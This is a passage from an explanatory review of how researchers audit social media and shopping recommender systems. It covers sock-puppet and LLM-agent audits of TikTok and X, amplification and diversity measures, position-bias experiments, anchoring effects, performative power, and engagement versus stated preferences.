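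They divided each day's viewing into half-hour blocks, counted the videos of each kind and fitted a trend line. They compared groups of puppets with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the observations and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, so a few extreme sessions can't decide the result. The feeds moved strongly towards the puppets' interests. TikTok reinforced an interest in US politics but tended to replace the misinformation topics with neutral videos.

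Puppets with different interests can be compared with each other, but many audits also use a control account, which does everything the test account does except the one thing under study. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits of the app with a control beside every test account. They expected a feed tailored to a user's tastes to contain more obscure videos. Between the first and last 125 videos, the average play count fell by 64% for accounts that liked or followed according to set interests, and by 66% for the controls, which neither liked nor followed anything. Without the controls, the 64% fall would have looked like strong personalisation.

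Researchers also use controls to measure how much feeds differ by chance. Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts at the same time with identical settings and behaviour, then compared their videos' hashtags using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags across both accounts. The average similarity was only 10%, so two feeds can differ greatly even when the users' settings and behaviour are the same.

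### When a language model plays the user

In KInIT's audit, the language model only labelled videos, and the script determined what to do with them. Morosini and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to select each account's response to every post. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, covering the US presidential election and its aftermath.

The accounts represented 14 invented people. For each one, the researchers combined an age, gender, race, education and city, drawn from census figures, with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. They gave GPT-4o a written description of this persona along with each post, and the model could like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They scheduled eight sessions a day for every account, each about ten minutes long, half on the ranked "For You" feed and half on the chronological "Following"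 feed. Together the accounts recorded more than 200,000 posts.

This design can separate who a user is from how the user behaves. Older and younger people do different things on X, so a difference between their feeds could come from either. Morosini and colleagues gave each persona 80 accounts with the same instructions. Twenty of them showed X the persona's own details, while three other groups of twenty each changed one detail: the age, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the internet address. The quantity of interest is:

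Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, s₁ and s₀ are two versions of the profile, and π is the behaviour, which stays the same. E is the average over many accounts.

Averaged across all the personas, changing the profile made little difference. Two of 18 effects were statistically significant at the usual threshold, but neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. When each persona was analysed separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and they pointed in different directions. Further tests on each outcome rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. X probably does respond to these profile details, but differently for different kinds of user. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory because each group had only twenty accounts.

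Morosini and colleagues report no comparison between the agents and human users, so nobody knows how closely the agents resembled people. They argue that the audit doesn't need a close match. If GPT-4o likes too many political posts, it does so for both the 25-year-old and 55-year-old profiles, and subtracting one result from the other cancels the error. That is reasonable for comparing profiles, provided the error adds the same amount to both. The argument doesn't hold for comparing the ranked and chronological feeds, because the agents' habits train the ranked feed. The researchers accept that these habits may have affected how much amplification they found.

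The agents were clearly unusual at least in how often they acted on posts. They were instructed to act on at least one post in five, whereas the volunteers who installed Horus liked or retweeted about one tweet in 150. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because reading replies counted as an action for the agents, but the agents probably gave X far more data about their interests than most people do.

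Other research gives reason to doubt that such agents resemble people. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) presents evidence against the common assumption that language models with invented personas reproduce the attitudes of the groups they represent, or the differences between those groups. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, popularity and network structure drive the agents' behaviour more than individual taste does. If agents on X behave the same way, the recommender would have less individual taste to learn from, and the audit could underestimate how much the recommender personalises people's feeds.

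Some researchers replace the platform's users with agents. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, ran 13,835 of them on a simulated platform to compare three ways of exposing people to more verified news. They suggest using such simulations to screen ideas before trying them on humans. This is a sensible use, because a simulation with invented users and an invented feed can help researchers choose which experiment to run, but a human trial would still have to confirm the effect.

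### Measuring amplification

The most common measure in political audits is the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = share of the ranked feed ÷ share of the baseline

A ratio of 1 means no amplification. Many studies subtract 1 and express the result as a percentage, so 1.2 becomes +20%. For example, Morosini and colleagues found that political posts made up 38.0% of the chronological feed and reported an amplification of 14.2%, which implies that these posts made up about 43% of the ranked feed.

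Whether a recommender appears to amplify a party's posts depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the party's posts make up 15% of all posts on the platform, 10% of the posts in people's chronological feeds and 12% of those in the same people's ranked feeds. Compared with the chronological feeds, the recommender amplifies the party (12 ÷ 10 = 1.2). Compared with all posts, it suppresses the party (12 ÷ 15 = 0.8). This could happen if the party's members post a great deal but have few followers, so that their share of chronological feeds is smaller than their share of all posts, and ranking makes up only part of the difference. Both ratios are correct, so the party could cite the second to complain of bias and its opponents could cite the first.

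Comparing a personalised feed with a chronological one shows what would change if users switched. The chronological feed favours frequent posters, so a ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the personalised feed is fair. X's two feeds also draw on different pools of posts, so Morosini and colleagues' ratios reflect that difference as well as the change in order.

A simulation can hold the available posts constant. *Auditing the audits* (2024) uses a simulation to test how far an audit's conclusions depend on its methods. The researchers trained models on the Horus volunteers' likes and retweets and used them to predict how 6,363 real French Twitter accounts would respond to tweets from people they followed. For each simulated session over 15 days in March 2023, they built a ranked feed and a chronological feed from the same tweets.

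In the simulation, the measured effect of the ranked feed depended on whether auditors counted people or posts. Reach is the number of users who see at least one post from a group, while impressions are the number of times its posts appear. If 80 users each see one post by a politician in the chronological feed, and 72 users see an average of 1.5 posts in the ranked feed, reach falls by 10% but impressions rise by 35%, from 80 to 108. Among far-left users in the simulation, the ranked feed reduced the reach of MPs from La France insoumise, a far-left party, by 9.7% but increased their impressions by 34.4%.

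Averages across all users can mislead too. In the simulated population as a whole, ranking increased impressions of far-right MPs' tweets by 69.6%, which looks like a preference for the far right. When the researchers divided users by their politics, they found that ranking mostly showed people more of the MPs they already agreed with. Far-left users also saw more of some far-right MPs, who shared their hostility to elites. A simple left–right scale would have missed this similarity.

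The simulation ranks tweets only by likes and retweets, leaves out tweets from accounts a user doesn't follow, and has no feedback loop. Its amplification figures for politicians ranged from 11.8% to 107.8%, whereas Twitter's own study consistently found more than 100%. The simulation is better evidence of how methods can alter a result than of how much Twitter amplified anyone.

### Measuring diversity and drift

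Diversity of exposure can mean a variety of topics, opinions or authors. *Auditing the audits* measures the variety of authors in two ways. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 when every followed account appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few accounts take up nearly all the space. Perplexity gives the effective number of authors:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

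Here pᵢ is the share of the feed that comes from author i. Four authors with a quarter of the feed each give a perplexity of 4. If one of them has 70% and the others have 10% each, perplexity falls to about 2.6, which means the feed is about as varied as one split evenly between two or three authors. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.45. Perplexity tends to grow as a user follows more accounts, so the Gini coefficient is more useful for comparing users who follow very different numbers of accounts.

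Neither measure depends on what the authors write, so a feed split evenly among fifty people who all hold the same opinion scores very well on both.

Drift is a change in the feed over time, and auditors measure it by comparing early recommendations with later ones. KInIT scored the balance between divisive and neutral videos from +1, when all were divisive, to −1, when all were neutral, and did the same for supporting and opposing stances. One way to calculate such a score is to subtract the second count from the first and divide by their sum. For example, 30 political videos and 10 cooking videos give (30 − 10) ÷ 40 = 0.5. If the score rises from 0 to 0.5 over two weeks, the feed has drifted towards politics. Only a comparison account can show whether the puppet's behaviour caused this, since the whole platform may have become more political over the same period.

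The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. When Mosnar and colleagues compared TikTok feeds in different countries using Jaccard similarity, location seemed to have an enormous effect. They then counted two videos as similar if the videos shared even one hashtag, or if a tag on one contained a tag on the other, as "cutecat" contains "cat". By this looser standard, American control accounts were 80% to 90% similar to each other and still about 65% similar to most accounts abroad.

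### The effect of assignment and the effect of compliance

Another problem with experiments on people is that participants don't always do what the researchers ask. For example, a hypothetical trial assigns 1,000 people to a chronological feed and leaves another 1,000 on the ranked feed. A month later, 80% of the first group are using the chronological feed, and so are 5% of the second group, who switched on their own.

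It would be a mistake to compare everyone who used the chronological feed with everyone who didn't. People who gave up on it may have been the heaviest users, or the most bored by their friends, and the comparison would no longer be between similar groups. Researchers therefore keep people in the group to which they were originally assigned and calculate the intention-to-treat effect:

ITT = average outcome of everyone assigned to the change − average outcome of everyone assigned to the control

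Suppose the outcome is hostility towards the other political party and the ITT is −0.06 standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely people differ on an outcome. This figure includes people who ignored the instructions, so it probably understates what the chronological feed did to those who used it. The usual correction divides the ITT by the difference in use between the groups:

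effect on compliers = ITT ÷ (c₁ − c₀) = −0.06 ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = −0.08

Here c₁ and c₀ are the proportions using the chronological feed in the two groups. The correction assumes that assignment affected people only by changing their feed, and that being assigned one feed led nobody to choose the other. It gives the effect only for people who would use the chronological feed if assigned to it but not otherwise, so the effect on people who refuse to use it remains unknown.

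The correction increases the margin of error by roughly the same proportion as the estimated effect, so it rarely makes an unclear result clear. The uncorrected figure may be more useful for judging a policy that only encourages people to switch, since many people would ignore the encouragement in real life too.

### What can go wrong

Sock puppets often behave in ways that people don't. Some audits of YouTube had their puppets follow every recommendation, and *Auditing the audits* cites evidence that real viewers don't do this. These audits can show where a chain of recommendations leads, but not how many people follow it to the end.

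Even harmless-looking settings matter, such as how many accounts a puppet follows and how long its sessions last. Earlier audits of Twitter used puppets that followed few accounts (between 55 and 59 in one case), although three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 and a third followed over 1,000. The puppets' session lengths were also largely arbitrary. *Auditing the audits* varied both settings in its simulation and measured outcomes such as the median age of the tweets users saw.

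| Simulated users | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Follow realistic numbers of accounts | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Read 10 tweets per session | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Read 50 tweets per session | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours |

Puppets with few friends make the two feeds look too similar. Somebody who follows a thousand accounts always has fresh tweets at the top of the chronological feed, while the ranked feed can draw on a much larger stock of older ones. Short sessions exaggerate the difference. The volunteers' median session on a computer was 30 tweets, and the researchers published the full distribution so that other auditors could copy it. Auditors can also match the number of friends. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), an audit of Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow, the puppets followed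 more accounts until they reached the median number for a comparable group.

Volunteers distort the results differently, because they choose to take part. In AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), Clément Henin, who had recently completed a doctorate on explaining algorithms, warns that only people keen on auditing will install a browser add-on. He prefers data donation, in which users share records that European privacy law lets them download. But donors also choose to take part, and people with the most embarrassing viewing habits are probably the least willing to share them. Sandvig and colleagues expected the same difficulty with health, money and race.

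*User Involvement in Recommender System Audits* (2025), a systematic review, finds that most audits treat users mainly as passive sources of data, and that the few involving them directly reveal problems that technical methods miss. Users sometimes find such problems on their own. In 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and the site's automatic cropping cut out Obama. Twitter later dropped the software and confirmed that it had favoured some skin tones.

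Findings about recommenders can also go out of date quickly. In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok had led the newspaper's automated accounts into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect. TikTok may have changed in the meantime, or the two sets of accounts may have behaved differently.

Mosnar and colleagues had a similar experience in early 2025, when they repeated TikTok audits from about three years before. They found that watching a video influenced the feed more than following its creator, the reverse of the earlier result. About one video in four was now an advertisement, and one in twenty was a livestream. The original puppet accounts had simulated an interest in a sports event that was long over, so the team had to choose new interests and could not tell how much of the difference came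 from the algorithm and how much from the videos.

A simultaneous control group helps when the algorithm changes during a study, because the change usually affects both groups. But it can't show whether the ranked feed was typical during the study, which is what the dispute over Meta's 2020 election experiments is about.

Randomised experiments usually assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anybody else. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails on a social network. If a new ranking makes Ana share fewer angry posts, her friend Ben sees fewer of them too, even if he is in the control group. The two groups become more alike, so the experiment underestimates the effect. Over time, people who write posts would also adapt to a ranking that applied to everyone, which a trial on a small fraction of users can't capture. Morosini and colleagues faced a similar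 problem within single accounts, because what an agent liked in one feed could influence what X showed it in the other.

Most people use social media on their phones, but most auditors work in a browser on a computer. Browsers are far easier to automate than apps, and the recommender may work differently in each. Martin Degeling, who has audited TikTok, told AlgorithmWatch that specialised tools can overcome some of the obstacles on phones. Browser extensions that record or reorder feeds also miss phone apps, so an experiment may change what a volunteer sees on a computer but not on their phone.

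Platforms also try, for good reasons, to keep out automated accounts, and they can't easily distinguish a researcher's accounts from a propagandist's. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during the study and fifteen more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to give up. Faulty connections may have contributed to the bans, since some of the servers meant to place accounts in a particular country were somewhere else. To avoid detection on X, Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses, created accounts gradually and varied the times of their sessions. Some accounts still dropped out, but the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between conditions.

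Auditors know something is wrong when they are banned, but Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warn in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that a recommender might instead detect sock puppets and treat them differently. The auditors would then keep collecting data that no longer represent what a person would see.

Mosnar and colleagues checked for hidden problems of this kind by requesting the puppets' records from TikTok under European privacy law. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only on the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received many of the experiment's likes and follows, which could explain why watching seemed to matter more.

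## How strongly does ranking steer what people choose?

People click the first item in a list far more often than the tenth, but this doesn't prove that the order influenced them. A good recommender puts the items people want most at the top, and those items would attract more clicks in any order. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes this problem on a website where customers look for professionals to hire. The professionals near the top get more enquiries partly because of their position and partly because they are better, and ordinary records don't separate the two effects. To plan their tests, the researchers assumed that position accounted for half of the difference between neighbours in the list.

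Randomising the order of the items separates the two causes. Platforms restrict outside access to their internal tests, as Pappalardo and colleagues note. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from data that a company chose to release or from browser extensions that rearrange the page.

### Hotels in random order

In 2013 the travel site Expedia released records of hotel searches for a data-mining competition. In about two-thirds of the searches, users saw Expedia's usual list, with the most relevant hotels first. In the rest, they saw the hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, a doctoral thesis in economics, used 166,036 of these searches to measure the effect of position alone.

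In the random lists, a hotel in one of the top five places was about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than a hotel in 21st place or below. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position had no measurable effect on whether they booked it.

Position can make a large difference to sales even when it doesn't change the share of clicks that lead to bookings. Suppose a hotel gets 1,200 clicks near the top of the list and 500 further down, and 7% of the people who click book in either case. It sells 84 stays from the higher position and 35 from the lower one.

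In Expedia's usual lists, people who clicked on a higher hotel were also more likely to book it. The random lists show that this was because Expedia placed suitable hotels near the top. An analyst with only the usual lists might have wrongly concluded that a high position makes people keener to buy.

Ursu also tested whether people favour the top of the list because they take a high position as a sign of quality or because looking further takes effort. Expedia often reserved the 5th, 11th, 17th and 23rd places for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. These pushed the hotels beneath them down a place without changing their order, so people had no new reason to think less of those hotels. People still clicked on those hotels less, which suggests that effort matters. In the 2018 journal version, also called *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu estimated that people behaved as if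 each further place down the list cost them $1.92. Earlier estimates, made without randomly ordered lists, were as high as $35.

Expedia released only searches in which the user clicked on at least one hotel, and it included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. Users who gave up without clicking may have been the least willing to scroll, so the true cost of a lower position could be higher than $1.92.

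### Recommendations and sales

Expedia's users had asked for a list of hotels and would have received one in any case. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a test in which some shoppers saw no recommendations. One of North America's five largest retailers ran the test on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013. The other shoppers saw a panel of about six other products when they opened a product page. The retailer chose these products based on either what similar shoppers had viewed or what they had bought.

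| | No recommendations | Based on views | Based on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 876,301 | 124,770 | 137,167 |
| Share who bought something | 1.46% | 1.52% | 1.47% |
| Items per buyer | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| Items sold per 1,000 visitors | 35.8 | 37.5 | 37.6 |

Both panels were associated with about 5% more sales per visitor. This could be partly luck, because very few of the more than one million visitors bought anything. The larger of the two gaps in the share of buyers is about 1.6 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large), and researchers usually require about twice. The test also missed any purchases made after the two weeks ended.

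An increase of 5% is much smaller than some of the figures that circulate in the industry. Lee and Hosanagar cite a 2008 estimate that nearly 35% of Amazon's sales originate from recommendations. Such figures usually include every purchase made through a recommendation, even when the shopper would have found the item anyway. A shop could truthfully report that a third of its sales pass through recommendations even if it would lose only a twentieth of its sales by removing them.

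Recommendations may also affect what people choose elsewhere in an app. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz reports a randomised experiment on Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations seemed to affect what people streamed in parts of the app that the experiment did not change. Their tastes may have changed, or they may have gone back to a podcast they had recently discovered.

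### Ratings pulled towards a prediction

Some services display a prediction next to an item, such as how many stars they expect the user to give it. Psychologists have long known that people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports three laboratory experiments that tested whether predicted ratings have this effect on people's own ratings.

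In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Some first read that a recommender had predicted they would give it 4.5, and others read that it had predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 among people who saw the high prediction, 2.78 among those who saw the low one, and 3.22 among those who saw none.

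It made no difference whether people saw the prediction before or after watching. A prediction shown afterwards can't have changed how much people enjoyed the episode, so it probably affected them as they settled on a rating. Some other participants read that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. Their average ratings were 3.08 and 2.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

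The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. The researchers showed some people its real prediction, others that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, and others no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised number rated their programme 0.40 points higher than those who saw the real prediction, and people who saw the lowered number rated it 0.12 points lower. People who saw the real prediction and people who saw none gave similar ratings.

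In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, with distortions from 1.5 points down to 1.5 points up. On average, each point of distortion moved a person's rating by 0.35 points. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) concludes that the effect grows in proportion to the distortion.

Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. The invented prediction of 4.5 was 1.28 points above the average rating from people who never saw it, but only 1.02 points above the average from people who did. If a service trains on ratings like these, it also learns partly from its own earlier predictions. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting the ratings afterwards works poorly, probably because the effect of anchoring varies so much between people and items. Some ways of displaying predictions reduced the effect.

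These experiments measured a rating given within minutes, which is weak evidence of a change in what someone wants. But displayed recommendations also shifted how much people were willing to pay, according to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the summary of a research talk.

Direct Message News searched the research literature for the study behind a more dramatic claim about recommendation labels that has spread online, and found no such study (*A viral statistic claims researchers added a 'Recommended for You' label*, 2026). The claim is that researchers added the words "Recommended for You" to one of two identical products, and the share of people choosing it rose from 48% to 65%, whether or not those people knew about the nudge. A company may have run an unpublished test, but until someone produces it, nobody should cite these numbers.

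The closest match that Direct Message News found was a 2018 experiment on contributions to cutting carbon emissions, with 214 students in Rotterdam. About one in five students stuck with a preset contribution, and telling them that it was meant to influence them made no significant difference. In the sitcom experiment, however, warning people that the recommender was unreliable did reduce its influence. Perhaps people discount a recommendation more readily when they doubt its accuracy than when they know its purpose, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

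### Performative power

Each of these experiments tests one change to one service. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of users and F is the set of changes the company could make. For each user u, z(u) is their behaviour now and z_f(u) is what it would be after change f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. For each change, the formula averages this distance over all users, and "sup" takes the largest of these averages.

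Suppose Ana and Ben each watch ten minutes of cooking videos a day. Under a new ranking, Ana would watch sixteen minutes and Ben four. Their average viewing would stay at ten minutes, so comparing averages would show no effect. But each person's viewing would change by six minutes, so the platform's performative power over these two users is at least six minutes. It may be greater, because some other ranking might change their viewing more. For the same reason, an experiment with any single change gives a minimum for the platform's performative power, provided that one user's feed doesn't affect another user's behaviour.

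Hardt and colleagues use the idea to separate two ways in which a company can improve its predictions. It can learn more about how people already behave, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If φ is the model in use and θ is a possible replacement, the replacement's error after launch is:

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first symbol in each pair of round brackets is the model that people are responding to, and the second is the model making the predictions. R(φ, θ) is therefore the new model's error on people's present behaviour, which the company can reduce by learning. The part in square brackets is the change in error caused by people responding to the new model. A company with little performative power can't change this part much, since people behave almost the same whatever it does, but a company with a lot of power may gain by steering them.

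In their theoretical model, this power is greatest for a monopoly that can personalise its decisions, and competition reduces it. Two companies offering perfectly interchangeable services can have none, because users who dislike one company's rules go to the other.

Hardt and colleagues took their first real-world estimate from an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average.

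Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the power of Google and Bing directly. They had 85 volunteers install a browser extension and search as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. It did this in about 40 milliseconds, too quickly for people to notice. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google, but not what people searched for.

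When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, the share of searches in which people clicked on it fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places lowered the share by 27 percentage points, which is well over half. Google's performative power, measured by whether people click on its original top result, is therefore at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than its replacements did, so people were also responding to relevance.

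The volunteers, whom the researchers recruited through personal contact, may not be typical of Google's users. But the result for a drop of two places is similar to one the European Commission had reported for the UK. The result may not carry over to social media feeds. People who type a query often stop at the first good answer, but in a feed they scroll past many posts in turn, so they probably care less whether a post comes second or third.

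### Ranking for the platform's own profit

A company that controls a ranking can use it to favour whatever earns it most, as American Airlines did with its booking system. In *Overcoming Hazards of E-commerce Recommender Systems for Social Good* (2026), a review of research on shopping sites, Kathriarachchi, Alam and Rashid note that shops sometimes promote their most profitable products, or less popular ones they want to clear from stock.

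In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for breaking competition law by favouring Google's own price-comparison service in search results. Google had changed its search algorithm in a way that demoted rival services, often by several places, and had given its own service eye-catching boxes that rivals could not use.

Google appealed, arguing among other things that the Commission's analysis contained methodological errors. The EU's General Court dismissed the appeal, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

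Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed their experiment with this case in mind. Their browser extension couldn't add shopping boxes to a page, but it could hide the ones Google displayed. By comparing pages with and without the boxes, the researchers could estimate how many clicks the top ordinary result lost to them, both when it kept its position and when it was moved down. One of the researchers, Carovano, works for the Italian competition authority, although the paper doesn't represent its views.

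| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top ordinary result |
|---|---|
| Add shopping boxes | 23% |
| Add shopping boxes and advertisements | 44% |
| Add shopping boxes and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add both and move the result down one place | 66% |

These figures cover only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The experiment's demotion was milder than many in the Commission's case, so the effect on Google's rivals may have been larger. But the experiment took place more than six years after the fine, with a different group of users. It is good evidence that Google can redirect a large share of clicks this way, but weaker evidence of how many clicks its rivals lost.

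Evidence that ranking steers choices does not show that shoppers were worse off. Hardt and colleagues stress that power is distinct from harm, and that inferring harm from power takes further argument. A search engine uses the same power when it demotes a fraudulent shop as when it demotes a competitor. To establish harm, researchers would have to look at what shoppers bought, what they paid and whether they missed a better offer.

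A company's interests also overlap a good deal with its users'. Ursu used the Expedia data to simulate a list that ranked hotels by how much people were likely to value them. Users gained, and in the thesis version bookings rose by at least 2.55%, so Expedia would have gained too. But hotels pay travel sites commissions of 10% to 25%, so a site could still earn more by ranking a hotel that pays 25% above a slightly better one that pays 10%.

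## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

A feed ranked by engagement serves people well only if the preferences their behaviour implies roughly match the preferences they report. Economists call these "revealed preferences" and "stated preferences". A hotel booking is usually a considered choice, so a travel site can learn a lot from it about what the customer wants. Social media platforms rely mostly on quicker reactions, and people often react to posts they would rather not have seen.

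What people engage with can differ from what they say they want, even when they are behaving sensibly. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may go on showing posts about the illness. People can finish a video because they enjoy it, are frightened by it or want to check whether it is true, and watch time alone can't reliably separate these reasons.

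### One user, two sets of preferences

Suppose Ana is watching short videos at midnight and has to be up at six. After five videos she would rather sleep, but each one draws her into the next, and she watches four more. The platform records nine finished videos, just as it would if she had been glad to watch them all.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict mathematically. It divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which compares the whole visit with other ways of spending the time. The user carries on whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, so the reflective self can end the visit only when an item lacks that appeal. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the likely loss of control.

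The model gives the expected length of a visit, in items, and its net value to the reflective self:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call an item's "moreishness", is the chance that the item appeals to the impulsive self, and q is the chance that the reflective self is still interested after each item. An item is worth v on average while that interest lasts, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The terms containing q describe the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the terms containing p describe the part after it has lost interest. The user stays away if the net value would be negative.

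The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of nine videos, but one is worth nine times as much to the user as the other. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, visits grow longer until the user suddenly quits the app, and the company, having seen only rising engagement, wouldn't understand why.

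The platform in this model is meant to make its users happy, and it fails only because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep emptying it. The same policy would work well for salad, and some videos appeal to both selves, so the model doesn't imply that everything engaging is bad for people. The model assumes, rather than shows, that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Experiments and audits are needed to find out how closely engagement with a particular feed matches what its users want on reflection.

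### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this question with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their personalised feed and hid the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

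Participants then rated all these tweets in random order. They judged which emotions each author expressed, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, any hostility towards political opponents, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological (SD) |
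|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
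| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people said they liked the tweets in the ranked feed very slightly more than those in the chronological one, but they liked its political tweets less. Yet in Twitter's own randomised tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so their behaviour did not match their stated wishes, at least on politics.

Milli and colleagues also built a hypothetical feed from what participants said they wanted. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those selected by Twitter's ranking, and they made readers feel happier.

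Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. Participants mostly wanted less hostility towards people like themselves. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the selection made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

When several tweets had the same score, the researchers chose those without hostility instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. But participants had rated the tied tweets equally, so the researchers were adding a goal of their own.

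The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets per person, around half of them selected by Twitter's engagement formula. That pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side, which people might have welcomed. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at one moment.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between X's ranking and people's broader values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of X in autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users about 19 such values and used a language model to detect them in posts. The values in posts from the accounts people followed matched their own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But X tended to promote the posts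 from those accounts that matched less well: the values that made a post more likely to be promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own.

### When likes stand in for replies

The scoring formula may be one cause. X adds up a post's predicted reactions, so many of one kind can make up for few of another. Under the 2023 weights, a 27-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like offset a one-point drop in the chance of a reply. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". They class likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quote-tweets as thoughtful ones. In their view, the formula lets posts that provoke quick reactions spread widely even when few people have anything to say about them.

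This would help misinformation if people mostly like and retweet it without much thought. Li and Gao looked for this pattern in 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election, about 2% of which linked to a news source whose credibility they could classify. They compared tweets with the same total engagement and calculated replies as a share of replies, retweets and quote-tweets combined. The share averaged 33.0% for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for those linking to high-credibility ones.

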